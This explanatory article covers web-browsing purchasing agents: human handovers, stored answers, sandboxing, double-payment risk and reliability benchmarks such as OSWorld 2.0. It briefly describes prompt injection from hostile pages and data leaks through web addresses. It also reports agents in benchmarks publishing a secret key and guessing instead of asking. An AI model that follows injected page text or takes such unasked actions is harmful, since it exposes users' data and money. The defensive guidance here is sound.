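# Virtual agents that do web tasks and ask people for help: reliability, stored answers and payments

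## What is a virtual agent that does web tasks?

A virtual agent that does web tasks is software that takes a job in ordinary language, such as "order a replacement valve from our usual supplier", and carries it out on websites for a person or a firm. It opens pages, fills in forms, presses buttons and sometimes pays. It uses a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write its own and can also produce the next action to take on a web page. When the agent reaches a step that it cannot or should not do alone, it passes that step to a person the firm chose in advance.

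People already use such agents, though nobody seems to know how much. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for senior managers from the consultancy Public Digital, Loosemore (2026) reported in August that agents were researching, filling in forms and complaining on people's behalf. They were also beginning to make payments by themselves, "albeit at the margins". He compares agents now to smartphones in about 2008, when the direction was clear but nobody knew the volumes.

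### Three products sold under one name

The term "virtual agent" is older than this kind of software, and vendors still use it for quite different things.

In customer service, "virtual agent" usually means a chatbot that answers customers and transfers the ones it cannot help. Google Cloud's *About virtual agents* describes a call-centre version that takes chats and calls, and can put the session in a queue for a human member of staff if it reaches the limit of its knowledge or hits a technical fault. Customers may hardly notice the transfer in a chat, because only the name and picture in the window change.

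IBM's *What is a virtual agent?* uses a slightly stricter definition. A virtual agent works out what the customer wants and then does it through the company's own systems, for instance by paying a bill, whereas a basic chatbot matches a request to a pre-written reply. IBM still advises firms to send anything outside the agent's remit to a person. In a survey that its research institute ran with Oxford Economics, 63% of incoming contacts fell within the average virtual agent's remit, and the software resolved 64% of those without human help. Multiplying the two averages gives a rough estimate that about 40% of all contacts ended without a person. The estimate relies on data from a company that sells virtual agents, and it may include contacts that ended with a wrong answer.

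Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that repeats a fixed sequence of clicks and keystrokes that someone has recorded or written. A script that copies invoice totals from one screen to another can run thousands of times without variation. If a button moves or a new question appears on the form, the script cannot adapt unless its writer planned for the change. IBM counts RPA as one component of a virtual agent, the part that carries out an action after the conversational part has identified the request, which helps explain why people confuse the two terms.

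A language-model agent starts with a goal instead of a script of steps to follow. It reads the page, chooses an action, looks at the result and chooses again, so it can attempt a website that nobody prepared it for. When a page is unfamiliar, a script tends to stop and somebody notices, while a language-model agent can choose a plausible but wrong action and carry on to the end.

Some products now fit more than one of these categories. ServiceNow's *Agentic conversations in Virtual Agent* (2025) documents a workplace tool whose older version answered a request for a dark roast coffee and perhaps a pizza by listing the functions that matched. The "agentic" version (the industry's word for software that plans and acts) splits the request into two orders and places one after the other. It works out its own steps, but it chooses among tools that an administrator has set up inside the firm's system,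 which is much more controlled than an outside website. The term "virtual assistant" is no clearer. IBM notes that it primarily means a person who works remotely, and some companies have sold assistants as software when people were doing the work out of sight.

From here on, "virtual agent", or simply "agent", means a language-model agent that carries out a multi-step task on websites.

### The user, the agent and the nominated person

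There are three parties on the buying side. The user is the person or firm the agent acts for. The agent does the work. The nominated person is the human the user has named to handle the steps that the agent will not or cannot do alone. The user and the nominated person may be the same person in a small business but rarely are in a larger one, where the nominated person may know nothing about a task until a message about it arrives.

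Unlike a customer-service agent in a call centre, which works for the company that owns the website, a purchasing agent works for the buyer. The person it asks for help is also on the buyer's side, whereas a customer-service chat is transferred to someone who works for the website's owner. When a purchasing agent visits a website, the owner may not know that software is involved. Loosemore points out that some agents identify themselves with a digital signature, while others act inside the customer's ordinary browser session, where the seller may see only a logged-in customer. A firm that uses a purchasing agent therefore cannot count on the supplier to notice when the agent goes wrong.

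In a handover, a step passes to the nominated person as a question, an approval or a takeover. With a question, the person supplies information and the agent carries on. With an approval, the agent proposes an action and the person allows or refuses it. With a takeover, the person operates the browser, perhaps to type a password that the agent should never hold, and then returns control to the agent.

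An agent often needs to ask questions before it starts work. Kowalczyk, in *Using agentic AI to curate tasks for users*, describes an experimental agent from the team that builds AI for GOV.UK, the British government's website. Before that agent can offer a parent useful tasks related to child support, it needs the parent to say whether they have registered the birth. That one fact is enough, and the parent can supply it without seeing anything else.

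An approval demands more of the person, because it only means something if they know what it covers. Government Digital Service's *How might AI agents make work visible?*, from the same government team, says people need a clear picture of what the agent proposes, what it is doing and what comes next if they are to let it act for them. Loosemore breaks a permission down into what the agent may do, how much it may spend and until when. Here, the scope of a permission means the tasks, sites, amounts, people and dates for which it holds, which includes Loosemore's limits. An answer to a question also has a scope, though people seldom state it.

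### A £480 part in 20 steps

Suppose a firm needs a replacement part that costs £480, and its purchasing agent has to order it from a supplier's website. The nominated person is a finance officer. The job takes 20 steps.

In the first six steps, the agent opens the site, signs in, searches for the part, picks it from the results, sets the quantity to one and goes to the checkout. At step 7 the site requires a cost centre, the accounting code that determines which department's budget is charged. The agent does not know the code, so it asks the finance officer, who replies "4410". The agent types this into the form, and the firm's system saves the reply so that the agent can reuse it without asking again. The agent then completes the delivery and invoice pages, pays, and saves the confirmation at step 20.

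If all goes well, the officer spends perhaps ten seconds on an order that might have taken a colleague 15 minutes. The order can go wrong at four points.

The agent can make a mistake that no later step reveals. Suppose the search at step 3 returns two versions of the part whose product codes differ by one letter, and the agent picks the wrong one. The site can still accept the order, take the payment and send a confirmation, leaving the firm with a part that does not fit. A finance officer who saw only a request for a code is especially unlikely to notice the error.

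The agent may also fail to ask when it should. The cost-centre box might already contain 4100 from an earlier order, and the agent might leave it there. The supplier has no reason to object, since it can use any code. The officer never hears of the order, and the mistake is found at the end of the month, if at all. A careful nominated person can help only with the steps that the agent asks them about.

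The third weak point is the reuse of stored answers. By "4410" the officer meant that this part, for this machine, belongs to the maintenance budget, but the system may have stored only "cost centre: 4410". If so, when the agent orders office chairs from the same supplier a month later, it finds a stored answer to the form's question and uses it. The answer was correct for the machine part but is wrong for the chairs, because the system didn't store what it applied to. Since the agent no longer has to ask, it can repeat the mistake on the next forty orders. It can also keep reusing a reply that was wrong from the start, such as a mistyped 4401.

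Finally, the officer answered a question about a code but may not have agreed to the £480 payment. They may have assumed that someone else had approved the purchase, or that the agent would check with them again before paying. If the software treats any reply as permission to finish the job, the agent will pay even though nobody has approved the payment. The problem is worse if the total changes after step 7, for instance because the agent chose express delivery. A firm can prevent this by requiring a separate approval that shows the supplier, the item and the final amount, though this means a second interruption.

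These faults can also combine. An agent that picked the wrong part at step 4 may ask a sensible question at step 7, and the officer's answer will then help it order the wrong part.

### Why firms want one

Virtual agents are appealing for work that is dull, frequent and slightly different each time. British heat pump installers do a lot of this work. Before or around the time of each installation, they apply to the distribution network operator, the company that runs the local electricity cables and needs to know about any extra load. Staff from Nesta, a British innovation foundation, spent a day in an installer's office. Nesta's *The challenges of distribution network operator applications for heat pump installers* describes operators with different email templates, requirements and lead times, and web portals that most installers reportedly avoid. In a 2024 Nesta survey, 19% of installers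 named unnecessary tasks or administration as the biggest obstacle to doing more installations. Unlike larger firms, small ones often can't pay someone to deal with the paperwork.

Nesta spent four months building an agent for this with the start-up Renbee. It monitors the operator's emails to the installer, works out what the operator wants, gathers the information, chases replies and submits forms. The developers masked personal details and added points where the installer must respond before the work continues. The division of labour is the same as in the purchasing example, but this agent works through email and a direct data connection to Renbee's platform, so it does not face the hazards that web pages pose to a browsing agent.

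Getting correct answers can also be difficult. An installer has to declare whether the new equipment will exceed the rating of the main fuse where the cable enters the house. Nesta found that the label on that fuse unit is often blank and sometimes wrong, such as a 60-amp unit marked as 100 amps. Usually only the operator's approved technicians may open the unit. The agent can't find the true rating by searching, so it has to ask the installer, who may answer in good faith from the label and still be wrong.

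How much time the agent saves is unclear. Nesta reports a working prototype, which Renbee then took over to develop further, but doesn't report how often its applications were correct. Nesta describes its evidence on delays of 3 to 11 days as anecdotal. One installer, Your Energy Your Way, told Nesta that these applications were not a major bottleneck for its business, because it books complex jobs weeks or months ahead and applies early. The case shows real demand and a sensible design, but it doesn't establish how reliable the agent is.

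*AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, a UK government press release from August 2025, describes a more ambitious plan for agents that fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments with public services. When someone moved house, one agent might update their driving licence, register them with a doctor and put them on the right electoral roll. Ministers wanted a prototype within six to twelve months and a possible national rollout from late 2027. They also claimed that agentic AI could already "reliably complete basic admin tasks", though a trial would have to establish that.

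The plans since then have been more modest. Two days after the press release, the Government Digital Service (2025), which runs GOV.UK, published a tender for a "virtual companion" that would give tailored guidance, starting with people entering or returning to work. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, announced that the government had chosen it to help build and pilot the assistant. Its announcement covers career advice, access to training and directing people to the right service, but not form-filling or payment. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* added that use would be optional and that a pilot should begin later in the year. In June, Dartford's *Starmer to pledge no community is left behind in the 'tech revolution'* reported the launch of an assistant for jobseekers,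 with a tool for writing CVs and an online trial of about three months. No results from that trial appear to be public yet.

The government's more visible product, GOV.UK Chat, is a chatbot in the older sense. It answers questions from official guidance but leaves citizens to fill in forms themselves. Hargrove (2026), in *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, announced its official launch in the government's app in May, by which time more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service (2025) had written in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* that the team was still exploring simple transactions and handovers to departmental staff. Kowalczyk's agent, which groups related tasks such as changes of address, runs only in a test environment.

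Private companies may offer agents that use public services for citizens before government does. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, wrote on 17 November that Britain's four main digital regulators had just told firms launching personal agents, including Meta's Muse, to talk to regulators "early and openly". In October the same regulators had pointed out that existing law applies to agents. He knew of no published position from anyone senior in government on agents that use public services for citizens.

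## How does the agent carry out a task on a website?

An agent from any supplier carries out a task on a website by repeating four steps. It observes the page, chooses an action, carries it out and checks what changed. The language model only chooses the action. An ordinary program, the controller, operates the browser and can block any action the model chooses.

OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, publishes a version of this loop for developers. The controller gives the model a task, and the model may first request a screenshot. The model then returns a short list of actions, such as left-clicking a point 405 pixels across and 157 down and typing text there. The controller carries out the actions it permits and sends the model a new screenshot. This repeats until the model returns no more actions. Microsoft documents the same cycle for Copilot Studio, its product for building business agents,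 and calls the stages perception, reasoning and action.

Developers can easily mistake an action the model has chosen for one that has been carried out. In OpenAI's version, a request has the status "completed" as soon as the model finishes writing it, before anything has happened on the page. Anyone who took that status to mean the action was done would log clicks that never took place.

Each new screenshot lets the agent check its last action. After it sets the quantity to one, the next screenshot should show a 1 in the box. Checking the whole task is harder, and OpenAI advises developers to inspect the saved result themselves instead of accepting the model's closing message. In one of its exercises, the agent makes a visitor badge for someone called Mira, and the controller reports an error unless the page contains the words "Badge ready: Mira". This check works because the developer knew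 the right answer in advance. For the £480 part, a controller could compare the product code on the confirmation page with the code in the original request, but if the user only typed "replacement valve", the controller has no original code to use.

### What the agent can observe

Page code is the text from which the browser builds the page. It contains exact product codes and prices, and often includes things not shown on the screen, such as the options in a closed menu. It is also long and full of styling and scripts unrelated to the order.

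The accessibility tree is a much shorter outline that browsers produce for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. It lists each control by its role and name, for example "text box, Cost centre". OpenAI's browser tools can give the model a similar outline, with the page's text and a list of labelled controls. Such an outline is precise if the site's builders labelled everything properly. If they put a button called "Select" beside each of two similar parts, the list may not show which button belongs to which part.

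A screenshot shows the layout, the photographs and the greyed-out button, and it works on any site a person can see, but it uses many tokens. Tokens are the units in which models process text and images, and firms pay by the token. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) puts each screenshot at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens. A model that can hold 200,000 tokens runs out of room in well under 100 screenshots. One screenshot for each of the 20 steps in the £480 order would need at most 36,000 tokens, but a step can take several actions.

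To deal with this, controllers discard old screenshots and, on long tasks, replace the earlier history with a written summary. Anthropic tells developers to keep the user's instructions word for word in that summary, because an agent that loses them strays from the task.

Fine detail can also disappear when the controller scales the picture down to 1280 by 720. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a very high-resolution monitor shrinks to about 5 pixels, and a one-letter difference between two product codes could become unreadable. The controller must also convert the model's click positions back to the size of the real screen, or every click will miss in the same direction.

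Some menus don't appear in the screenshot because the operating system draws them outside the part of the browser that the controller captures. Anthropic points out that the model then appears to be failing at the task when it just can't see the menu. Many products combine screenshots with page text for reasons like this.

### How it can act

Clicking at a position on the screen is the most general method, since it needs no special support from the site, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. If the controller can instead select a control by its name or its place in the page code, the action still works after the control moves on the screen, though it may fail if the site's developers rename the control. For workflows that a person has recorded for the agent to follow, Anthropic suggests storing both the control's name or code location and its screen position, with the position as a fallback.

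The model can also write a short program for the controller to run. One script can read every search result, pick out the matching product code and fill in a whole delivery page. This saves time because the model doesn't need a new picture after every keystroke. OpenAI recommends this method for its GPT-6 Astra model, with individual clicks as an alternative.

The saving comes from looking at the page less often, which also makes errors easier to miss. Anthropic warns that if the first action in a batch misses, the rest run on a page that is not in the expected state. It recommends batches for self-contained work, such as filling several fields, and advises against them where a failure would call for a new plan. On the £480 order, a batch would suit the address fields but not the steps from the basket to payment.

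A person who allows one script may be allowing dozens of actions, so OpenAI tells developers to build permission checks into the functions the script calls. Instructions to the model can supplement those checks but can't replace them.

Through a programming interface, or API, the buyer's software can send the supplier an order as structured data, without using the screen, and get back an order number or a specific error. This is much more dependable than clicking, but the supplier has to offer an API and the buyer has to connect to it. Microsoft describes its screen-operating tool as especially useful where no API exists.

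OpenAI also has a more restricted method, called Decisions, for cases where the developer can list every permitted action. The model can only pick from that list, so it can't invent a click. But like a recorded script, this method can't handle a page that the developer did not foresee.

### Magentic-UI and the £480 order

An agent needs a way to track its progress through a 20-step order. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research that tracks progress and involves a person in the work. A component called the Orchestrator directs the others. WebSurfer operates the browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer handles documents. UserProxy represents the user, so the Orchestrator can assign work to a person just as it does to WebSurfer.

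The Orchestrator begins in planning mode. It asks the user a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan in plain English. Each step has a title, details and the name of the component that will do it. The user can edit the plan or request another, and work starts only when the user accepts one.

In execution mode, the Orchestrator repeats this cycle:

1. It writes a progress ledger, a short assessment of the current step. The ledger records whether the plan needs to change, whether the step is complete, what to do next and which component should do it.
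2. If the plan needs to change, the Orchestrator returns to planning and seeks the user's approval for a new one.
3. If the plan still holds and the step is complete, it moves to the next step, or writes a final answer if none remain.
4. It sends the next instruction to the chosen component and starts again.

These plans are short. The median plan had two steps on three of the four sets of test tasks, and the longest had nine. For the £480 order, a likely plan would be to put one part in the basket, complete the checkout pages, and pay and save the confirmation. WebSurfer can take several actions for each instruction, so the first item on the plan might cover the order's first six steps.

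If the user accepts that plan, the Orchestrator instructs WebSurfer to find the part. WebSurfer returns a list of its actions and a screenshot of the basket, and the next ledger marks the step as complete. At the checkout, WebSurfer reports that the site requires a cost centre. The plan is still sound but the step is unfinished, so the Orchestrator sends its next instruction to UserProxy, asking which cost centre the order should use. It receives the reply, "4410", in the same way as any other component's output and instructs WebSurfer to type it in.

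If the part is out of stock, the ledger should show that a new plan is needed. The Orchestrator might then propose another supplier, but it has to wait for the user to accept.

The ledger is useful, but a language model writes it from the same screenshots and reports that misled WebSurfer. If WebSurfer chose the wrong version of the part, the model can still mark the step as complete because the basket contains one part. Mozannar and colleagues' tests suggest that the system depends heavily on a clear signal from the site. In one set of browser puzzles, a page revealed a password only when the system had succeeded. The system replanned in 52.9% of those tasks, roughly the same as its failure rate, because the missing password showed that it had not finished. In tests without such a signal, it had to decide for itself when to stop. A supplier's confirmation page is a weaker signal than the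 password because the site also confirms orders for the wrong part.

In Magentic-UI, the user is also the nominated person. A firm with a separate finance officer therefore needs a way to send the agent's question to the officer while the task waits. OpenAI's *Agents API* provides part of this by keeping the session available and signalling the firm's software when the agent needs input. Magentic-UI also blocks some actions until a person approves them, and it can save a plan for later use.

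### What surrounds the agent in a firm

Magentic-UI runs its browser in a container, a sealed-off environment with no access to the user's files, browsing history or existing logins. OpenAI similarly recommends a fresh browser profile or a separate desktop. If a hostile page misleads the agent, the damage is limited because the browser isn't logged in to the user's email or bank. Microsoft advises firms to use dedicated machines and to give the agent's account only the permissions it needs. Its tool became generally available in May 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), and runs on pools of cloud PCs.

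Firms can also give the agent a list of permitted sites, but these lists differ in what they block. In Magentic-UI, the user has to approve any site not on the list. Microsoft's preview documentation describes a control that stops the agent from acting on an unlisted site but not from opening it. For example, an agent restricted to microsoft.com can still open the Bing search engine but can't click on anything there.

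Just opening a page can do harm. The page may contain a prompt injection, text that the agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. The web address can also carry information out of the firm, and OpenAI counts visiting an address that contains sensitive data as sending that data. A firm that wants a proper barrier should therefore block unlisted sites in the browser's settings or on the network, as both companies recommend. If the supplier takes payment through another company's site, the list of allowed sites must include that site too, or the order will stop at the last page.

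An isolated browser starts with no accounts signed in, so the agent needs a way to sign in. In Copilot Studio, the firm saves a username and password with the web address where they apply, and the software enters them when a sign-in page appears at that address. The passwords stay encrypted in Microsoft's storage or in a vault that the firm controls, and Microsoft's *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation* claims that the AI model never receives them. Tying a password to an address should also help protect it from imitation sites.

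Hiding the password does not limit what the agent can do once it has signed in. Sharing an agent can also give other people access that its author did not intend to give. Microsoft warns in its preview documentation that, by default, anyone using a shared agent can act with the author's access on the configured machine.

Logins also expire. The browser session is separate from the model's conversation, and OpenAI warns that continuing the conversation does not restore a lost login. If the finance officer replies "4410" after lunch, the supplier's site may have signed the agent out and emptied the basket, while the model's history still shows a half-completed checkout. So the agent should look at the page again before typing anything.

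Card details need even more care than passwords, and the simplest protection is to keep the card number away from the agent. The firm can save a card in its account with the supplier, or arrange to pay by monthly invoice. Otherwise the nominated person can take over the browser and type the number, as an employee does in Mozannar and colleagues' example of booking a shuttle. OpenAI treats typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, even if nobody has pressed "submit". Microsoft goes further and says its tool is not intended for making financial transactions. A firm that followed this advice would have the agent fill the basket and leave the payment to a person.

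The controller should also stop a run that goes on too long. OpenAI's sample program stops after 20 responses from the model, each of which can contain several actions. The controller could also limit the time a run takes. On a set of live websites, Mozannar and colleagues found that successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and unsuccessful ones 237 seconds. A four-minute limit would have ended nearly half of the unsuccessful runs, along with some slow runs that would have succeeded. If a run is stopped just after the agent has pressed the payment button, someone has to check whether the order went through.

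That person will need a log of the agent's actions. Anthropic recommends recording every action with a screenshot. Microsoft offers a replay of the session, a list of actions with their positions and times, and a record of which saved credentials the agent used. The firm should store these logs carefully, because the screenshots may show prices, addresses and account details.

### Why forms are difficult

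Many forms show their rules only after someone breaks them. The cost-centre box might accept only four digits, but the site may not check until the agent presses "Continue", and the error message may then appear at the top of the page, out of the agent's view. Anthropic gives the example of a "Submit" button that does nothing until the user ticks the box accepting the terms. An agent that has discarded its earlier screenshots can easily repeat the same mistake, so its summary should record what failed and what fixed it.

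Microsoft warns that its agent has trouble with drop-down lists, date pickers and custom-built controls, and that it can get stuck in a loop when the screen doesn't match what it expected. The same task can also turn out differently on a second attempt because a page loaded more slowly. In a study of 12 people using Magentic-UI, four were disappointed that it collected only the options visible before scrolling. On a supplier's website, an agent that does this could miss the correct version of the part because it is further down the page.

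Pages also change while the agent is waiting. In one of OpenAI's examples, the controller checks just before an approved click that the target is still in the same place. Without that check, a click the finance officer had approved as "Continue" could land on "Express delivery" if a late-loading banner pushed the buttons down the page.

Websites use puzzles called CAPTCHAs to keep software out. Under OpenAI's guidance, the agent must ask the user immediately before solving one. Magentic-UI can pass the puzzle to a person, who works in the same browser, but two of the 12 participants still could not get past some CAPTCHAs. The site may have been checking the browser as well as the answer. If so, a person would have to place the order from their own computer.

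### How to avoid ordering twice

The most expensive uncertainty is whether an order went through. Suppose the agent presses "Pay £480" for a part, the page hangs, and the controller stops waiting after 30 seconds. The request may never have reached the supplier, it may have produced an order whose confirmation was lost, or the supplier's system may still be processing it. The screen looks the same in all three cases. If the agent presses the button again, the firm may pay £960 for two parts, but if the agent gives up, the firm may not get the part.

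The controller should never report a timeout to the model as a failure, since a model that reads "payment failed" will probably try again. OpenAI similarly notes that the 30-second timeout in its sample limits only how long the controller waits for a script written by the model, so the script may still be running. After a refused action, OpenAI also requires developers to tell the model what did and did not run before the model continues. Likewise, if the reply to a payment is lost, the controller should tell the model that it pressed the payment button once and received no answer.

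A firm can guard against duplicate payments before the agent pays by giving each purchase its own order number, having the agent enter that number in the supplier's reference field, and recording the payment attempt in a log outside the model's conversation. The controller can then block a second payment for the same number, even if the first attempt is no longer in the model's conversation or the program has restarted.

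After a timeout, the agent should open the supplier's order history and search for the number. If the order is there, the agent saves the confirmation and the job is done. If it isn't, the agent should wait and look again, because some sites take several minutes to list a new order. The agent should also search before the first attempt, in case an earlier run already bought the part. Similarly, in one of OpenAI's exercises, the program won't start if the note it is supposed to write already exists, so that a note from an earlier run can't be mistaken for a new success.

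Many payment APIs help prevent double charges by letting the buyer's software attach a unique code, called an idempotency key, to each request. If a request with the same key arrives twice, the seller's system returns the original result without charging again. An agent that clicks through a website usually can't add such a key, and it can't tell whether the site has its own protection against a double click.

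A supplier's system can take a payment and then fail to create the order, so an empty order history doesn't prove that no payment was taken. If the order still doesn't appear after a reasonable wait, the agent should not try to pay again but should pass the problem to the finance officer, who can check the card account and phone the supplier.

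## How often does it get the whole task right?

An agent can get almost every step right and still fail at a large share of its tasks. If it performs each of the 20 steps of the £480 order correctly 98% of the time, and mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of a correct order is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about a third of the orders go wrong. At 99.5% per step, about 90% of orders are correct. To get 99% of orders right, the agent could make only about one mistake in every 2,000 steps.

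The risk of failure compounds over repeated orders in the same way. If the agent has a 90% chance of completing each order, it has a 59% chance of completing five in a row.

Real steps aren't independent, though. An agent that types 11 in the quantity box may see the mistake in the next screenshot, correct it, and still complete the order correctly. If it caught and corrected half of its mistakes, its 98% accuracy per step would in effect be 99%, and 82% of orders would succeed instead of 67%.

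Mistakes can also share a cause. If the agent misunderstands which valve the firm wants, the search, selection and payment are all wrong, but the firm loses only one order. Mistakes that cluster in one order spoil fewer orders than the same number scattered at random. However, trying again is less likely to help, because the agent will probably misunderstand the request in the same way. And if a supplier redesigns its checkout, every order placed there that week may fail.

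A firm therefore can't work out its success rate from the accuracy of single steps. It has to run whole orders and look at what the supplier recorded.

### Getting the same task right every time

The task success rate is the share of attempts in which the whole task ends in the correct state. Two agents with the same 90% rate can fail in very different ways. One might fail occasionally at every kind of order. The other might always complete nine kinds and always fail at the tenth, so the firm can avoid the failures by giving that kind to a colleague.

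The two agents differ on pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. For five attempts, the agent that fails now and then scores 59%, while the agent that always fails one kind of task scores 90%.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The task's score is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. This is the share of groups of k runs that contain no failure. If nine runs out of ten succeed, 36 of the 45 pairs contain no failure, so the task's pass^2 score is 80%. The tester then averages the scores over all the tasks.

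Developers often publish the similarly named pass@k instead, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. It rises as k grows, whereas pass^k falls. Pass@k suits work where someone can keep the best attempt and throw the others away, which is not possible with payments.

Agents can solve far more tasks at least once than they solve every time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (April 2026), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a set of tasks in browsers, office programs and other desktop software. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. It solved the other 42% or so in some attempts but not others.

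They then ran several models three times on each task. The third column below is calculated from the one-run rate, assuming every task is equally hard.

| Model | One run | All three runs, if tasks were equally hard | All three runs, measured | All three runs, clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 19% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 35% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 13% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

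The measured figures are far better than the simple multiplication predicts, because the agents almost always complete some tasks and almost never complete others. This is fairly good news for a firm, which will learn much more from ten trial runs of its own most common order than from an average over somebody else's tasks.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspected three causes of inconsistency and tested each by changing it.

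The researchers first tested the effect of randomness. A language model normally picks its words with some randomness, so the same page can lead to different clicks. Switching this off in three smaller models helped two and hurt the third, whose pass^3 fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. When the researchers changed only the appearance of the desktop, Claude's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell by about four points, which could be noise, and Kimi's hardly changed.

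The second suspected cause was vague instructions. The researchers rewrote the tasks to specify what a correct result would look like, which gave the improvements in the last column of the table. They took the details from the program that marks the tasks, so part of the gain may come from telling the agent what that program checks for. Clear instructions still matter for purchasing, because "Order a replacement valve" leaves the agent to guess the version, delivery speed and budget, and it may guess differently from one order to the next.

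Telling the agent what had gone wrong and letting it retry up to five times raised pass^3 further, to 63.2% for GPT-5, 70.6% for Claude and 63.4% for Kimi. A simulated user gave this feedback after seeing how the marking program had judged the attempt. A finance officer has no such program to check the agent's work, and an agent can't retry an order it has already paid for.

The last factor was the agent's choice of plan. Even with clear instructions, an agent may use the site's search box on one run and browse the catalogue on the next, and one route may fail more often. The researchers had a model study earlier runs and write a plan for later ones. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1%, and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell after the first round, then recovered most of the loss. Claude often solved tasks with code, and the researchers suspect that this made changes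 the reviewing model couldn't see, so its advice was incomplete. A recorded plan is worth trying, but the firm should test it before relying on it.

### Full completion and partial credit

Tasks in the original OSWorld take a person about two minutes, and by mid-2026 the best agents completed around 80% of them. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June, has 108 much longer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a guide, find the right amount among messy receipts, look up an employee's details in an old report, react to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency before it submits the claim.

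The testers built their own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, so that they could inspect exactly what state the agent left them in. They gave each run a full completion score, which counts a task only if the agent earns every mark, and a partial score, which adds up the marks from the task's checkpoints. Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints.

At launch the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8% on the same runs. On the £480 order, an agent could earn most of the marks by getting the supplier, quantity, address and cost centre right, even if it ordered a version of the valve that doesn't fit.

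The agents did much worse on long tasks than on short ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of the tasks that take a person 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the plotted models completed any longer task. The agents could click and type well enough, but they lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived while they worked, guessed instead of asking and skipped their final checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes, so they rarely attempted the recovery that could rescue a 20-step order.

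Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task attempted, or roughly $350 per task completed.

In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its newest model, reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Comparing this with the earlier 20.6% doesn't show how much agents improved over the summer, because OpenAI's figure is a partial score, which gives credit for partly completed tasks. It also comes from an August version of the test and uses only the tasks that work without internet access, whereas the 20.6% covers all 108 tasks.

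The closest launch figure is therefore the partial 54.8%, and even that is only loosely comparable. OpenAI's table is a better guide to progress because it compares models on the same subset. Astra scored 72.6% on it, compared with 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with 75 for Sol.

A completion rate can't be calculated from a partial score. At launch, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). Astra very probably completes more tasks than the June models did, but OpenAI's table doesn't show how many.

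The software around the model can also affect the score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that uses both typed commands and clicks on OSWorld 2.0, while most of the official entries in its comparison only click. It also uses a different model to play the user and help with the marking. A difference between two published scores may therefore come from the tools or the marker.

Astra scored well below 100% on other recent office tests. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, it scored 41.4%, more than double Sol's 18.1%. On Agents' Last Exam it scored 59.3%, though only about a third of that test's public tasks depend mainly on graphical software.

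None of these tests matches the £480 order. The order takes a colleague 15 minutes, which is longer than a typical task in the original OSWorld and much shorter than one in its successor, and the agent will visit the supplier's site repeatedly. The agent's success rate could plausibly fall anywhere between the two sets of results. That range is too wide to plan around, so the firm needs to measure its own rate.

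A firm should also check for damage that the final order doesn't show. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent uploaded a project as instructed but published a secret access key with it. Another noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space and still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio. OpenAI reports that on an internal safety test, made of tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, the failure rate fell from 22.0% for Sol to 2.4% for Astra. This is encouraging, although OpenAI was testing its own product.

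### What firms let agents do alone

Firms that use agents at work mostly avoid the long, free-ranging tasks in these tests. IBM's experience with its Computer Using Generalist Agent (CUGA) is an example. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites modelled on real ones, CUGA completed 61.7% of tasks overall, 58.3% of those on the shopping site and only 35.4% of those that involved several sites.

IBM then piloted CUGA in a business that recruits staff for client companies. It switched off the agent's browser because the browser did not meet the company's governance requirements (Shlomov, Oved and colleagues, 2025, *From Benchmarks to Business Impact*). The agent could only read data through 13 APIs. It answered questions such as which recruitment channel to favour for a vacancy, and logged where each figure came from.

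In this much safer setting, CUGA scored 87% on 26 test tasks. No whole number of tasks out of 26 comes to 87%, so the figure must average several runs or include partial credit. In most failures, the agent should have declined to answer because the available data couldn't answer the question. Shlomov and colleagues estimate that CUGA could cut the time to an answer from about 20 minutes to between two and five, but they base this on simulated work and limited feedback from analysts. The pilot is evidence that a general agent can look things up quite well inside a company, but IBM never let it change anything, so the pilot doesn't show how often it would place an order correctly.

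Such caution is common. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They focused on 86 systems that firms had deployed or were piloting. Among the systems whose builders answered the question, 68% ran for about ten steps or fewer before a person had to step in, and 47% ran for fewer than five.

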